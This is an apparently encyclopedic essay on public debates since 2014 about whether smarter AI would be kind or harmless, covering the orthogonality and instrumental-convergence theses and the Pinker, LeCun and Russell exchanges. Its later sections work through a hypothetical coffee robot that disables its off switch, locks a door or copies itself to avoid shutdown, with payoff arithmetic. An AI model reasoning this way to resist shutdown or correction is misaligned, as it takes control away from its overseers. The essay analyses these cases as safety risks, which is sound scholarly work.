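# The belief that smarter machines will be kinder or harmless, in public AI risk debates since 2014

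## What is claimed, and the thesis it is set against

Since about 2014, scientists, technology executives and public intellectuals have publicly debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could seriously harm people. The usual warning is that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could pursue it so effectively that it harms people, perhaps to the point of extinction, even if it hates no one. A common reply is that this misunderstands intelligence, because a machine far smarter than people would also be kinder, or at least would have no wish to rule them.

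That reply contains two claims, and speakers often add a third. The *benevolence claim* is that greater intelligence makes an agent more moral or kinder. (An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcome, whether a person or a program.) The *no-dominance claim* is that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate, so a machine's intelligence alone is no reason to fear it. The *safeguards claim* is that competent builders will give machines harmless goals or constraints and correct mistakes in time.

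A person could hold any one of these three claims and reject the other two, though they are easy to confuse because each is reassuring. The standard argument for worrying about AI applies differently to each. It rests on two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which both depend on a particular use of the word "intelligence".

### Intelligence and goals

In ordinary speech, "intelligent" can also suggest "sensible" or even "wise". The people who warn about AI use the word more narrowly. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still quotes this definition. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same sense,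 to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

These definitions do not specify what the goals are. A critic may fairly object that this settles the argument by choice of words, since most people would not call a being intelligent if it devoted its whole existence to something pointless. Bostrom can accept the critic's richer definition, because his concern is what a system would do, and a system that failed every test of good sense could still plan well enough to have great power over the world. Redefining intelligence to include goodness does not make any machine safer. It only changes the question to whether the machines people build will be intelligent in that richer sense.

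A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues as a means. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains at practically everything, and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It pursues steel, money and factories only as means to that goal. Bostrom worried that a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the paperclips stand for whatever goal the team produced by accident.

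### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Orthogonal means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. Finding a good plan takes the same skill whether the goal is to make people happy or to make paperclips.

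The thesis has minor but real caveats. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong says more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that just checking them would cripple the agent. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

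Armstrong was writing against the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality", as he put it in an earlier draft, also titled *General purpose intelligence*. He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who think this way to give positive arguments for their view.

If greater intelligence pulled every machine towards the same decent goals, a builder who wanted a paperclip maximiser would always fail, even if they knew about the pull and did everything possible to engineer against it. Or suppose that somebody built an oracle, a machine that only answers questions about the likely results of actions, and attached it to a cruder program whose goal is paperclips. If that program queried the oracle for the action that yields the most paperclips, the pair together would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who denies the thesis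 has to explain why this could never work. These are good arguments that no law of nature forbids a brilliant machine with a worthless goal. They are weaker on which machines people can actually build, as Armstrong concedes. He thinks that his results make the thesis more likely for those machines but don't prove it.

Bostrom's 2003 paper allowed that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence could surpass humans at it, but added that its designers would still have to specify its motivations. *Moral competence* is the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements. *Moral motivation* is what moves an agent to act on moral considerations, and an agent might lack it while understanding them well. A paperclip maximiser could be good at moral reasoning and use it to predict what people will object to, which would help it get round them.

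Bostrom finds support for this in David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rest the thesis on Hume. Some moral realists hold that a fully rational being who grasped the moral facts would have to act on them. Even if they are right, a machine could excel at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

The thesis concerns only what is possible, though people often read more into it. It leaves open how often intelligence and good conduct go together, and it would remain true even if nearly every clever machine behaved well, provided that a clever and vicious one could exist. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists that runs from the humane (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton). The list illustrates the idea but cannot settle whether intelligence and good conduct are correlated, even among scientists.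 He also notes that particular teams will build the first advanced AIs, using particular methods and aiming for a narrow range of goals. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

Bostrom goes further in places, saying it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence with a trivial goal than one that values human welfare. He made this empirical guess years before companies trained general-purpose systems on vast amounts of human writing. If it is wrong, the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

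### Instrumental convergence

The reason to fear a paperclip maximiser comes from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Orthogonality alone gives no such reason, since the maximiser might make paperclips without doing harm. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first made the case for convergence in detail in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later named the thesis.

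The paperclip maximiser has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because there would then be fewer paperclips. It also has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because its future self would then make something else. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would all raise output, and that matter could include people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and one of the best-known pessimists about it, says the machine does not hate you, but "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted this argument in order to answer it.

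A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

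This argument does not require a wish for power. Omohundro's word "drive" is therefore unfortunate, and Bostrom objects to it because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, yet nobody would call that a drive.

The argument has provoked a good deal of anger. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he had expected listeners to start asking how to design safe systems, but at some of his lectures they stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

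Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the part about resources into mathematics, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the universe into *n* regions and let the agent's utility be a sum over the states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Suppose that people live in region *i*, and that Uᵢ is constant, so the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Resources from region *i* can still add to the agent's options elsewhere, and can never reduce them. The best strategy therefore includes taking those resources if they make a better outcome possible in another region and the agent can get them without using more than it gains. The agent will trade and cooperate with the inhabitants only while that brings in more resources than force would.

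Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and that the real world does not divide into independent regions. I don't dispute the derivation. The question is whether its premises will hold for real machines. The model's agent always picks the best available strategy, and its utility function gives no weight to the people in its way. Force is the best strategy only if it is also available and takes few resources.

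Proponents of the thesis state its limits. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a few odd cases in which an agent would rewrite its own goals, for instance by adding a desire for retribution to deter its enemies. Bostrom allows that an agent without cheap technology, or one among rivals of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

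### Which claim conflicts with which thesis

| | Orthogonality thesis | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence claim | Conflicts: outright if intelligence guarantees goodness, otherwise as a forecast | No direct conflict, since a kind agent needs means too |
| No-dominance claim | Consistent | Conflicts |
| Safeguards claim | Consistent | Consistent, though convergence makes the engineering harder |

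If the benevolence claim means that intelligence is enough to make an agent good, a single highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would refute it. Many people mean something looser, that smarter machines will mostly turn out kinder. The mere possibility of an exception does not refute this looser claim, but the claim does conflict with Bostrom and Armstrong's conclusion that nobody should forecast a machine's goals from its intelligence. Only evidence about real machines could decide between the two views.

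Some defenders of the benevolence claim start from instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". But this kind of cooperation lasts only as long as it serves the agent's goal, so a paperclip maximiser would betray its partners if it expected to get more paperclips that way.

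The no-dominance claim starts from a premise that Bostrom shares. He warns against reading human passions into machines, and in 2003 he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that served humanity with no desire to revolt. If final goals can vary freely, a smart machine need not want to dominate. So when the psychologist Steven Pinker makes this point against people who worry about AI, he is asserting part of the orthogonality thesis. They disagree about whether a machine with no drive to dominate is therefore safe, because under instrumental convergence an agent can have a reason to take control without that drive. Anyone who argues that such a machine is safe has to deny that future systems will pursue goals single-mindedly enough to seek control, deny that taking control would serve those goals, or rely on safeguards.

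Accepting orthogonality therefore commits nobody to alarm. Caplan readily agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice".

According to the safeguards claim, builders will engineer AI systems to counteract Omohundro's drives, which he defines as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The aim is what researchers call *alignment*, the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its builders, or people in general, want it to pursue. Neither thesis rules out alignment, but instrumental convergence makes it harder, since a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Such a system might also behave well for as long as good behaviour served its goal, so a perfect record would be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

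### Before 2014

Yudkowsky once held the benevolence claim. On a mailing list in December 1998, Bostrom doubted that superintelligence implies morality, because some very intelligent humans are very wicked and it is possible to recognise the good without acting on it. Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's remedy, to build in strong moral drives, "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted a machine that would seek out correct answers, and he thought it immoral to make sure that it was kind to humans. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have and how they meant it to apply. Yudkowsky later criticised his old view in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. As he reconstructs it, he had reasoned that if life has no meaning then no choice matters, so one may as well assume that it has a meaning and build a superintelligence to find out what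 it is. He was assuming that any mind that worked out what it should do would then have to do it. He says that he does not trust his memory of this, but the 1998 messages support his account on the main point. He gave the view up slowly, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes himself in 2001 as conceding a little at a time without ever admitting to a mistake.

For years, specialists argued about this on mailing lists and blogs and in workshop papers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post from that July, found little difference between the book's arguments for orthogonality and those in the 2012 paper. By 2015, Pinker and the biologist Mark Pagel were among those answering warnings like the book's in print.

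## 2014 to 2018: fears of AI as a projection of male dominance

Edge is a website where scientists and other intellectuals publish short essays and comment on one another's work. In November 2014 it published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought the fear of a machine takeover came more from religion than from engineering. Lanier (2014) imagined a swarm of cheap drones that fly around killing people, and argued that it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled them, since they would kill people either way. Edge's editor, John Brockman, mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his introduction and invited comments.

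Pinker instead commented that people who feared intelligent machines were really picturing an aggressive man. He expanded on this idea in 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think.

### Pinker's essay

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, grants that reasoning is a kind of computation, so a machine could in principle match or exceed the human mind. He doubts that anyone will build one, because a useful device need not copy a person any more than the car had to copy the horse. He calls the fear of computers running amok a waste of emotional energy, closer to the Y2K bug (a date-storage fault that many people expected to cause chaos in 2000) than to the Manhattan Project.

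He says engineers will build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws and food processors, and that progress is slow enough to leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. He also asks why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. He argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and that human despots and serial killers are products of the natural selection that shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many prophets of technology never consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines". He says a human villain with a robot army would need technical brilliance, a perfectly loyal and secretive team, and a good deal of luck.

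Pinker restates the orthogonality thesis when he writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had pointed this out within days of the 2014 comment. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) welcomed his agreement with Bostrom but said he had misunderstood the worry. Its example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Such a machine would have the same reasons as the paperclip maximiser to seize resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

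That is a good answer to the passage about alpha males, but MIRI overstates its case when it says that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. Bostrom himself made exceptions, such as an agent among rivals of similar power. MIRI did mention the objection that a machine might not maximise anything, and referred readers to Bostrom's book for a response.

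The separation of intelligence from goals is not reassuring by itself, because an intelligent machine need not want to spare people any more than it need want to rule them. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) treats the same premise as a reason for worry. He compares a future full of happy and varied minds with one in which most matter has become paperclips. If a mind prefers the first, he says, one can trace where that preference entered the system and imagine a slightly different mind with the opposite preference, which better knowledge of the world would not reverse.

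Yudkowsky and Pinker contributed to the same collection, but Yudkowsky was not replying to Pinker's essay. Omohundro (2015) recalls in *Edge Essay* that contributors had not seen one another's answers when they submitted their own.

### Self-interest and evolution

The biologist Mark Pagel develops the evolutionary side of the argument in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce, and that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". He concludes that machines are inherently selfless and will easily learn to cooperate, and he looks forward to driverless cars that travel nose to tail at high speed without getting angry.

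Pagel would worry if machines had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive and could alter their behaviour, because they could then become self-interested and eventually capable of unspeakable acts. He thinks people would have to set this in motion and that it would not happen overnight. He also thinks it has nothing to do with intelligence, since some viruses do unspeakable things to people.

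This explains why a laptop does not resist being switched off, but it does not cover a machine with work to finish, such as MIRI's pi calculator. That machine has a reason to stay on even if it does not fear being switched off the way an animal fears death. Competition for survival can produce a machine that protects itself, but a goal and some foresight might too.

S. Abbas Raza, the editor of the website 3QuarksDaily, went further than Pagel. In *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he doubted that anything less than a fully Darwinian process could give a creature purposes of its own. However, the standard worry about AI does not require a machine to have its own purposes, since the paperclip maximiser pursues a goal its builders gave it.

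Pinker's contrast between evolved minds and designed ones has also become less clear. Engineers train modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever scores well, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Much of what the systems learn from is human writing, which includes many examples of despots. Training differs from natural selection, and this does not show that such systems want to dominate anybody, but their lack of testosterone is no longer enough to rule this out.

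John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, agreed that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs, but he drew more careful conclusions. His law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby 2015) is that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He inferred that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, only ever larger bundles of idiot savants. He wrote that people and other animals are "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", while the AIs of 2015 were not. Their motivations were trivial and unconnected to any full picture of the world, and they could do only a few things, such as running a refinery. He thought that giving AIs desires and the power to act on those desires "would be insane".

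Tooby's argument is much closer to Bostrom's than it sounds. Tooby considered those AIs safe because of what they lacked, and engineers can add what is missing. Companies now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. Whether these systems have anything like desires is open to dispute, but they can certainly act, so Tooby's essay gives less reason for comfort now than it did in 2015.

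At least one contributor to the same collection did express the kind of view Pinker criticized. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power", like people. But he specified power "both physical and computational", which seems to mean electricity and processors at least as much as dominance over others.

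### Female lines

AI could develop along female lines, and the orthogonality thesis allows for it. But Pinker says this will happen "naturally", which suggests that machines will be harmless by default, and nothing else he says about goals supports this. He accuses other people of reading a human temperament into machines, but he does the same with a different temperament. Women are as much a product of natural selection as men are, and a machine that resembled them without sharing their history would need some other source for the mildness he has in mind.

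Even if AI lacked aggression by default, that would not be enough to make it safe. Pinker imagines an AI with "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization", but the pi calculator has no such desire either. To be safe around people, a powerful machine would have to give their interests some weight when those interests conflicted with its goal.

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the remark in his column *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017). In Shermer's version, Pinker suggests that the peaceful outcome is "equally possible", a stronger claim than the original, which complained only that many people never considered it. Edge, which had published the original remark, then repeated Shermer's wording in its notice of the column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017).

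Pinker moved in the same direction in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *We're told to fear robots*, an extract adapted for Popular Science, uses shmoos in place of women. Shmoos are blobby creatures from the comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker writes that a designed AI "could just as easily" think like a shmoo. He gives no evidence on the practical question of how easily engineers can produce one temperament or the other.

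A year later, Pinker contributed a chapter titled *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* to *Possible Minds*, a collection that Brockman edited. He repeats much of this passage there but leaves out the women and the shmoos. He says only that no law turns intelligent agents into ruthless megalomaniacs, which Bostrom could accept.

### Safeguards

In the 2015 essay, Pinker acknowledges the worry about side effects, that an AI might be so clever at attaining one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would disregard another, such as human safety. He answers that this worry assumes AI will arrive faster than engineers can design precautions. Here his argument depends on the claim about safeguards, and in particular on people noticing mistakes in time, rather than on anybody's psychology.

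The best evidence for that is in the 2019 chapter, where Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations and designs. He complains that people who predict disaster write as if this had never happened.

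Cars did become safer, which is a fair reason to expect that engineers will try hard. But that progress relied on counting deaths from accidents over decades, and no car had a reason to resist repair. If a system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed badly, there would be no accident statistics to learn from.

In his Edge answer, Yudkowsky challenges this way of learning with a thought experiment. Engineers show an AI examples of happy, smiling people and label them as valuable. At first the AI goes around making people smile, and every test seems to confirm the approach. Later it becomes clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology and covers the universe with tiny smiley faces, so the favourable early feedback was worthless. The example relies on an extravagant leap in technology, and Yudkowsky admits that the algorithms of 2015 were too weak for anyone to test solutions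 to such problems. Still, to answer it, Pinker would have to show that dangerous faults will appear while a machine is weak enough to correct.

Pinker replied in 2018 that such scenarios refute themselves. In his view, they assume that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would make elementary blunders of misunderstanding. He said that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it, because intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

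Pinker was right about language, since today's AI systems seldom take such requests literally. But Yudkowsky's machine may know exactly what the engineers wanted and still not have the goal of providing it. Pinker ought to accept this possibility, because he says in the same extract that goals are extraneous to intelligence. He cannot use that separation to dismiss the power-hungry robot and then abandon it when the worry is a robot that understands people but is indifferent to them. If builders managed to make "do what people mean" the machine's actual goal, better understanding would make it safer, but they would have to engineer that goal.

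Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it "building bridges." Pinker takes this to mean that safety is already an ordinary part of the work, but it can equally be read as a demand that AI researchers make safety an ordinary part of theirs. Russell was an odd ally for Pinker, since MIRI had been pleased to note that Russell's reply to the 2014 Edge discussion echoed some of its own points.

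Pinker also argues that without human cooperation, an AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need somebody to manufacture it, which takes factories, materials and energy. This is a serious objection to stories in which a machine takes over within hours of being turned on. It is weaker against the possibility of a slower takeover, because people may cooperate willingly. Businesses have strong commercial reasons to connect AI systems to the work they want done.

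### The pace of progress

In 2015 Pinker said human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been". That would put it between 2030 and 2040, so it is too early to say whether the estimate was wrong. His own expectations have fared worse. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and thought there would probably never be a sustained economic motive to build a machine with the powers of the human mind.

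In the same collection, Omohundro (2015) reported in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* that major corporations had invested billions of dollars in these technologies in 2014. He expected investment to increase dramatically if the consultancy McKinsey was right that they would create over $50 trillion of value by 2025. Investment did increase dramatically, whether or not McKinsey's figure proved right.

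In 2018 Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. But DeepMind, the Google company that Shane Legg had co-founded in 2010, was openly trying to build it. In the 2019 chapter Pinker described the AI of the time as limited to problems that don't require step-by-step or abstract reasoning. Companies now sell general-purpose systems that write software and work through mathematical proofs.

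The forecast failed, and the argument had relied on slow progress to give people time to correct errors. Companies still release AI systems one version after another and fix faults between them, much as he said they would, but they no longer have the "plenty of time" he promised.

In 2014 the people who were worried about AI also expected slow progress, so slow progress would not have settled the dispute. MIRI cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. It added that Bostrom put more of the probability in later years. MIRI wanted work to begin early because it expected the safety problem to take several decades. Yudkowsky made the point with an analogy from Russell, that if aliens radioed to say they would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug it off because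 sixty years is a long time.

### Shermer, Torres and the later replies

Pinker repeated his argument in a video for the website Big Think, and The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, summarised the Edge essay. Shermer included Pinker's argument among four reasons for scepticism in his 2017 column. He argued first that disaster requires a long chain of ifs, any of which might fail. Second, he wrote that AI is developing slowly enough for people to add checks, including the "big red button" that DeepMind had devised for switching an AI off. Third, he quoted Pinker to argue that the fear rests on a false analogy with human minds. Fourth, he claimed that a machine that wanted anything would have emotions, so people could punish it for behaving badly.

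Shermer describes the paperclip maximiser accurately near the start of the column, but the argument he takes from Pinker does not apply to it, because the scenario does not project human psychology onto the machine. The button does not remove the danger either, since the maximiser would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. Shermer also appeals to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Anyone able to calculate that rate would find it was zero, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to calculate it.

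*Irrational AI-nxiety*, published in Quillette that December, made a parallel argument. Its author, a psychologist, compares the fear of AI with the fear of aliens and ghosts, and suggests that evolution made people wary of unfamiliar minds because strangers were often dangerous. Pandas and sloths are far smarter than wasps and much less aggressive, and people have bred dogs to be both clever and tame. The psychologist argues that aggression is a complicated adaptation that does not arise automatically from intelligence, so an AI "will have whatever emotions we wish to give it". The animals are decent evidence that intelligence does not produce aggression, but the conclusion about AI also assumes that builders can reliably give a machine the character they want, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt. Dog breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and the dogs were never smarter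 than the breeders.

Critics mostly focused on the alpha-male passage. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an article that urged readers to take AI seriously, quoted the 2014 version, in which Pinker asks why robots would want to "massacre bystanders". The passage is easy to answer on its own because it claims that intelligent machines need not seek dominance, but leaves out the safeguards and slow progress that the 2015 essay relies on.

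The fullest reply of these years came from the writer Émile P. Torres, who was answering a longer article by Shermer in *Skeptic*. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), Torres quotes Pinker at length and says that no serious AI expert fears an "evil" machine. Torres points out that people destroy ant colonies when they build suburbs, without hating the ants. Torres also rejects Shermer's point about emotions, citing the mathematician Olle Häggström, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target.

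The ant example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must be hostile to be dangerous. But Pinker had already considered a machine that harms people as a side effect, and had said that engineers would prevent it. Torres does address the question of time, though in reply to Shermer, and argues that AI differs from other technologies because an AI could design a better AI, which could then design a better one again. Cars cannot do this, so their steady improvement is a poor guide to how AI will develop. Torres concedes that no one knows how likely this runaway process is. The essay is weaker on Pinker himself. Torres repeats an unnamed researcher's wish that somebody would tell Pinker to read anything on the subject besides news stories, but never mentions that Pinker and the researchers agree about goals.

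In *A Difficult Topic*, his contribution to the 2015 collection, Bostrom (2015) does not discuss dominance. He complains that many senior intellectuals are unaware of recent work and tend to reduce any complex new idea to a familiar cliché. He also says that the problem of controlling a superintelligence might have an easy solution, or that things might go well without any special effort. He therefore leaves more room for Pinker's conclusion than MIRI or Torres did. Years later, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker was still objecting to the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a line that a reader quotes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*.

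## 2019: the argument over a coffee-fetching robot

Yann LeCun, who built AI systems himself, later championed Pinker's argument. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the trainable programs behind most modern AI. On 26 September 2019, Scientific American's blog network published *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun had written with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. LeCun linked to it on Facebook, and in the comments he and Zador argued with Stuart Russell, while Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the award with LeCun, tried to work out where they disagreed.

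### Horns and orangutans

LeCun and Zador, like Pinker, separate intelligence from goals. They think people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together among our often violent primate ancestors, whose clever individuals gained rank and left more offspring. But intelligence is one adaptation among many, they argue, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Natural selection gave even the simplest animals a drive to survive, but AI systems never went through it and had no need to evolve that drive, so people can give an intelligent system any goal.

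LeCun and Zador conclude from other animals that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in closely cooperating groups with no clear hierarchy. The males of both species fight over females. LeCun and Zador suggest that if humans had evolved from orangutans or elephants, people would be less inclined to think that an intelligent machine must want to rule.

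Like Pagel's essay, the article overlooks that an unfinished task can also give a machine a reason to survive. LeCun and Zador cite HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a machine that turns on its crew to preserve itself. But in the film, HAL says the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardise, so it is protecting the mission at least as much as itself.

LeCun and Zador expected armies to use AI as a weapon, and they worried about lost jobs and growing inequality. But they ended by promising that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command", which does not follow from anything they wrote about evolution.

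### The robot and its off switch

Russell had been answering this argument for years. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, cited a 2015 interview with LeCun for the view that an AI has no reason to resist a shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, Russell later listed excuses for ignoring the risks of AI, including the claim that builders can simply leave out human goals such as self-preservation. He replied that a dead robot would have trouble fetching the coffee, even though death isn't bad in itself.

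The quarrel had also become personal. Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". He added that if you threaten a robot fetching coffee, it will kill you, because it has to counter any risk to the coffee. LeCun quoted the passage in the Facebook thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had not used that word, but LeCun's reading was understandable.

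Ben Pace copied out the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Elliot Olds, a commenter, first asked why LeCun never addressed instrumental convergence. Russell then described a toy example in the form of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance partly determines what happens next, and the best policy collects the most reward on average.

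The robot in Russell's example gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing that button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

For example, suppose a milder robot disables its own off switch but leaves the human alone. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and if the switch still works, there is a 0.01 chance that somebody turns the robot off first. Disabling the switch takes time and trouble, which lowers the robot's payoff by *c*.

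Leave the switch alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

Disable the switch: 1 − *c*

The robot disables the switch whenever *c* is below 0.01. If *c* is 0.001, for example, its expected reward is 0.999 instead of 0.99. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of a shutdown would be enough for the robot to disable the switch.

Russell said nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation". The mathematics is right, but it applies to a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. LeCun mostly replied that no competent person would build such a machine.

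### LeCun's five answers

Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers. The first was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This is correct in the model, since disabling the switch after delivery would make the robot lose *c* and gain nothing. But many useful machines have ongoing jobs. Suppose the robot has to bring a coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 0.01 chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers. On average, it would deliver about 96 of the 365 cups. Disabling the switch on the first morning would gain it about 268 cups, compared with a hundredth of a cup on the single errand.

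LeCun's second answer was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. Later in the thread he compared this to building cars without brakes. A safeguard term is part of the objective and subtracts reward for bad behaviour. If the designers subtract 1 when the robot disables its switch, the robot leaves the switch alone. With *c* at 0.001, any penalty above 0.009 would be enough.

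But the robot may have other ways to get the same result. Suppose it can lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, with a penalty of 0.002 for doing so.

| What the robot does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the switch | 0.999 | −0.001 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 0.998 | 0.998 |

With the penalty in place, the robot locks the door. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might then send the person on an errand or copy its program to another machine. Any such route will leave it better off if the route lowers its reward by less than 0.01 and carries no penalty. The designers could instead try to penalise any loss of people's ability to switch the robot off, but they would have to define that loss precisely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier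 attempt to adjust a robot's goals so that it would accept a shutdown. At best, the adjustment left the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

LeCun could fairly reply that the robot has very little to gain. If its objective gave even modest weight to what people want, a gain of 0.01 would not justify locking anyone out, whichever method it used. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi made a related point in the thread, saying that a coffee robot should have priorities that let it understand that coffee is not worth a human life.

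The philosopher David Thorstad develops this into an objection to the whole argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the fact that power would be useful to an agent does not imply that the agent will pursue it, much less that it will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

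Thorstad is right about the inference, and this is a better defence than a list of penalties. It works only if the machine has those other goals and gives them enough weight. Rossi conceded that giving a machine the right values was "still a research challenge". Richard Mallah, another commenter, said there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

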